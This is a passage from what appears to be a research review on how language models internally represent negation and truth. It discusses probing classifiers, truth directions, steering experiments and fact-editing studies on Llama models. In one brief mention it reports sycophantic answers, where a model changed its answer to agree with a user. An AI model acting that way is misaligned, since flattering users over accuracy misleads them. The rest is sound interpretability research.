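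The early layers provide the strongest evidence for the mismatch account. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a classifier could detect "not" at the negated phrase by layer 4 in the base version of the same model. For several layers after that, the activations at the end of a sentence still seem to reflect mainly whether the two names go together. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different sentences and token positions, but it suggests that the model detects "not" well before combining it with the stored fact. The middle layers, where G becomes dominant, are also where information about negation affects the model's answers.

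*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reported an earlier sign of this shift. In the early layers of Llama 2-13B, affirmative and negated statements about cities separated along opposite axes. In later layers the axes were at right angles, and in still later layers they were aligned. The equation predicts this sequence because the axis for affirmative statements is G + P and the axis for negated ones is G − P. Their dot product, |G|² − |P|², goes from negative through zero to positive as G becomes longer than P.

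More capable models may make the shift more completely. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained classifiers on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. The table shows how many of the six topics passed the test in each model.

| Model | Layer they used | Topics passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 12 of 32 | 0 |
| Llama 2-13B | 13 of 40 | 4 |
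| Llama 3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 33 of 80 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct | 33 of 80 | 6 |

Four kinds of classifier gave similar results in the stronger models, so the limit seems to come more from the models than from the classifiers. As a control, Bao, Zhang and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1-8B's weights with random ones. Classifiers on one topic then scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so training had created the structure that the classifiers detected.

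The pass mark was low, though. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted, which in the equation means only that G was longer than P. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama 3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found G and P to be equal. The same model might have passed on all six topics a few layers later. The result for Llama 2-7B is harder to explain this way, because that model failed on every topic at the same depth, but its classifiers might also have done better in later layers.

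Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the larger models in the table have no comparable measurements across layers. The general direction also has limits within the models they studied, where classifiers trained on simple facts did much worse on statements that require counting, such as claims about how many of five cities are in Germany.

### Truth, plausibility or expectation?

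G might track something that usually goes along with truth, such as how probable the text is. Truth and probability tend to go together in affirmative statements, so those alone can't show which one G tracks. Adding negated statements can separate the two, because models often assign higher probability to the false ones.

Marks and Tegmark measured how the truth of a statement correlated with the log-probability Llama 2-70B gave it. The correlation was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and 0.95 for those translating Spanish words. For the negated versions, it was −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model ranked "France" above every other country.

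Marks and Tegmark also trained classifiers to distinguish probable from improbable text that made no factual claims. On datasets where true statements tended to be less probable than false ones, these classifiers did worse than chance at identifying truth. Classifiers trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities generalised much better to other negated statements. Text probability behaves much more like P than like G, the general direction, so G can't be tracking it. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a feature for "close association", as between Beijing and China, could explain the opposite axes in early layers. They also acknowledge that they can't separate truth from common belief using such simple statements.

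*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether truth classifiers track what a listener expects to hear. It placed true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A listener would then expect false statements, so the true ones counted as lies.

A classifier that learned from these examples to track expectations should also work on ordinary statements, where the true ones are expected. One that learned literal truth should score close to 0, because its training labels were reversed. In Llama 3.3-70B, the score was about 0.28, which is closer to the result predicted for literal truth but far from conclusive. Classifiers trained on ordinary statements scored only about 0.55 on the dishonest speaker's statements and on a set of sycophantic answers, in which the model had changed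 its answer to agree with a user.

When Ying and colleagues trained a classifier on all these kinds of statement together, it did well on all of them. They conclude that models have some directions that work for many kinds of truth and others that work for only one. Their datasets vary the kind of truth, such as fictional or ethical, but not polarity, so the results don't show how these directions work for negated statements. The results do show that a classifier can appear to detect truth but fail on statements where truth and expectation differ.

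### From decoding to use

Marks and Tegmark tested whether models use the information that these classifiers find. They gave Llama 2 models statements about Spanish words, each followed by "This statement is:", and shifted the activations at the end of the statement along a truth direction. They then measured how much this changed the difference between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". A score of 0 means that the shift had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones, or the reverse.

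In Llama 2-13B, the direction between the average true and average false affirmative statements about cities scored 0.77 for turning "false" into "true" and 0.90 for the reverse. Adding negated statements to the data used to compute the direction raised the scores to 0.85 and 0.97. In the equation, averaging over both polarities cancels P and leaves only G. The higher scores therefore suggest that G can change the model's verdicts without P, which is some of the best causal evidence for the falsity account.

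However, all the statements they intervened on were affirmative. A direction trained on probable and improbable text also worked fairly well, with scores of 0.70 and 0.54, even though it doesn't track truth. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on affirmative translations, so moving a statement towards "probable" could easily make it look true. Repeating the experiment on negated translations would separate truth from probability, since only the truth direction should still move false statements towards "TRUE". Bürger and colleagues also left interventions on G and P to future work.

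More recent evidence on how models choose answers is less favourable. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to layer 15 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the log-probability gap between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the gap by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects change the odds by only 5 to 7 per cent. The general direction may have done worse partly because it also reflects sycophancy, which has little to do with answering factual questions. Still, the model seems able to hold information about truth that has little influence on which answer it gives.

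*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing a denied claim. Models were shown a premise marked "correct" or "incorrect", such as a description of a picture in which four children are playing in water, followed by a hypothesis, such as that the children are wet. Classifiers then estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true from the model's activations. If the model represents a premise marked "incorrect" as false, that premise should no longer support the hypothesis.

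For Llama 2-7B, the table shows average probabilities for hypotheses that follow from the premise. They come from the most accurate layer for a classifier whose training data included premises marked "correct".

| Premise | Science facts | Picture descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Marked "correct" | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Marked "incorrect" | 0.60 | 0.81 |

Marking a science premise as incorrect removed about three quarters of its effect, but marking a picture description as incorrect removed less than a quarter. The model has never seen the picture, so it has no stored fact that contradicts the denial, yet the description still made the hypothesis look likely. This may be partly due to the classifier, which could have learned to detect whether a hypothesis resembles the text before it. But a classifier trained without premises also showed no sign that the denial had an effect.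 It gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.67 after a correct description and 0.71 after an incorrect one.

In Llama 2-13B, Schouten and colleagues also moved the activations of the premises. When they pushed affirmed premises towards "false", the probability of hypotheses that followed from them fell by up to about 10 percentage points, and the probability of hypotheses that contradicted them rose. So a premise's activations affect how the model represents the next sentence. But the researchers measured this effect along the same direction they had used to move the activations, not in the model's answers. Unrelated premises also shifted the probabilities more than half as much as relevant ones, so these classifiers respond to much besides logical support.

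These models are now old. Doan and colleagues' experiments on newer models did change actual verdicts, but only about invented events.

### Editing a fact and then denying it

Researchers can also test what "not" does by editing a stored fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied nine editing methods to Llama 3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, changing 2,000 facts from each of four datasets. One edit made the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French". They then changed "is" to "is not" in the prompt and had the edited model complete it. They also tried the reverse, editing the model to produce "English" after "is not" and then testing it on the prompt with "is".

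The table shows how often Llama 3-8B gave the edited answer, in per cent, with the range across the nine methods.

| Dataset | Edited "is", asked "is" | Edited "is", asked "is not" | Edited "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 96–98 | 67–77 | 76–86 |
| ZsRE | 94–96 | 83–89 | 82–92 |
| MQuAKE | 78–97 | 52–65 | 67–82 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78 | 4–8 | 34–56 |

On three of the datasets, the models usually gave the edited answer even when the prompt contained "is not". Editing a denial into a model also usually implanted the denied claim. Liu and colleagues conclude that the editing methods create a shortcut from the name to the answer without teaching the model the fact.

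The way the edits work makes this unsurprising. They change a weight matrix W by an amount Δ so that

(W + Δ)k ≈ m

where k is the activation at the last token of the subject, "Darrieux", and m is an output that leads the model to say "English". In these prompts, "not" comes after "Darrieux", so it can't affect k, and the edit adds the same vector with or without it. Any effect of "not" has to come from later tokens. An edit that makes "English" come out after "is not" will therefore tend to do the same after "is".

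The middle column doesn't show that edited facts resist "not" more than ordinary facts do. Liu and colleagues' main results include no comparison with unedited facts, and in Yoon and colleagues' tests, an unedited Llama 3.1-8B repeated most of its correct answers after "not" was added. On Wiki-Counterfact, "not" nearly always removed the edited answer. Liu and colleagues don't explain this, and they describe the Wiki-Counterfact rates as higher than those on the other datasets, though their table shows they are lower.

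A second test is better evidence that preferring an answer differs from marking a claim as true. Liu and colleagues asked the edited models whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. The correct answer after the edit is always "true". On Multi-Counterfact, Qwen2.5-7B completed the sentence with the edited answer in 65 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the method, but answered "true" for the full statement in only 27 to 37 per cent. The edits had changed the model's completions much more than its true-or-false answers.

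Part of this gap may come from the wording. The instruction to judge the statement comes before "Darrieux" and changes k, so the edit may have less effect. A model that tends to answer "false" would also score badly, and the test doesn't check for this by including statements with the old answer. But if preferring "English" were the same as marking the claim true, the gap should be much smaller.

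*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could tell if a text contained a hallucination, meaning a claim that the facts don't support. The models wrongly flagged negated text. This fits the mismatch account, which predicts that a model will treat a true denial such as "Paris is not the capital of Spain" as wrong. Editing negated facts into the models slightly improved their judgments of negated text, but worsened their judgments of the original text on one dataset.

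None of these experiments has an edited model classify denials of both the old and the new fact as true or false. After an edit that moves Spain's capital to Paris, the model should classify "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" as true and "Paris is not the capital of Spain" as false. If only its completions changed, the edit would have altered its preference for a name without changing which sentences it classifies as true. If its classifications reversed for the affirmed sentences but not for the denied ones, it would be comparing names and ignoring "not".

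### Writing a false sentence and judging it false

The preference and falsity accounts can both be right about the same model because they concern different points in the text. At the end of "The capital of Spain is not", the sentence is incomplete and the model has to predict the next word. In Yoon and colleagues' account, nothing checks whether that word would make the sentence false. After "Madrid" and the full stop are added, the model can process the whole sentence, and G can develop in the middle layers at the last token.

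Llama 2-70B favoured "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", but its activations still separated true negated statements about cities from false ones. So a model can write a false sentence and, a token or two later, hold information that the sentence is false. To avoid the error, it would have to assess a possible ending before writing it. BERT's completion of "A robin is not a" with "bird" is therefore weak evidence of how BERT would have represented the finished sentence.

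The preference account fits completion tasks best, including the edited facts. The falsity account fits short, finished factual statements in the middle layers of Llama 3 and later Llama models. Asking the model whether a statement is correct may also change what it computes. Poulis and colleagues found that when the prompt included that question, truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original ones. So a model that correctly answers "false" when asked may not have used the same representation when it only read the sentence.

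Researchers could test this most directly by shifting G and P separately while a model reads denied statements, then recording its verdict, its preferred completion and its answer to a follow-up question, such as where Spain's parliament meets. If G represents falsity in a way the model uses, shifting it should change the verdict and the follow-up answer, whether or not the sentence contains "not". If shifting G changed only the verdict, G might only prepare the model to output "true" or "false".
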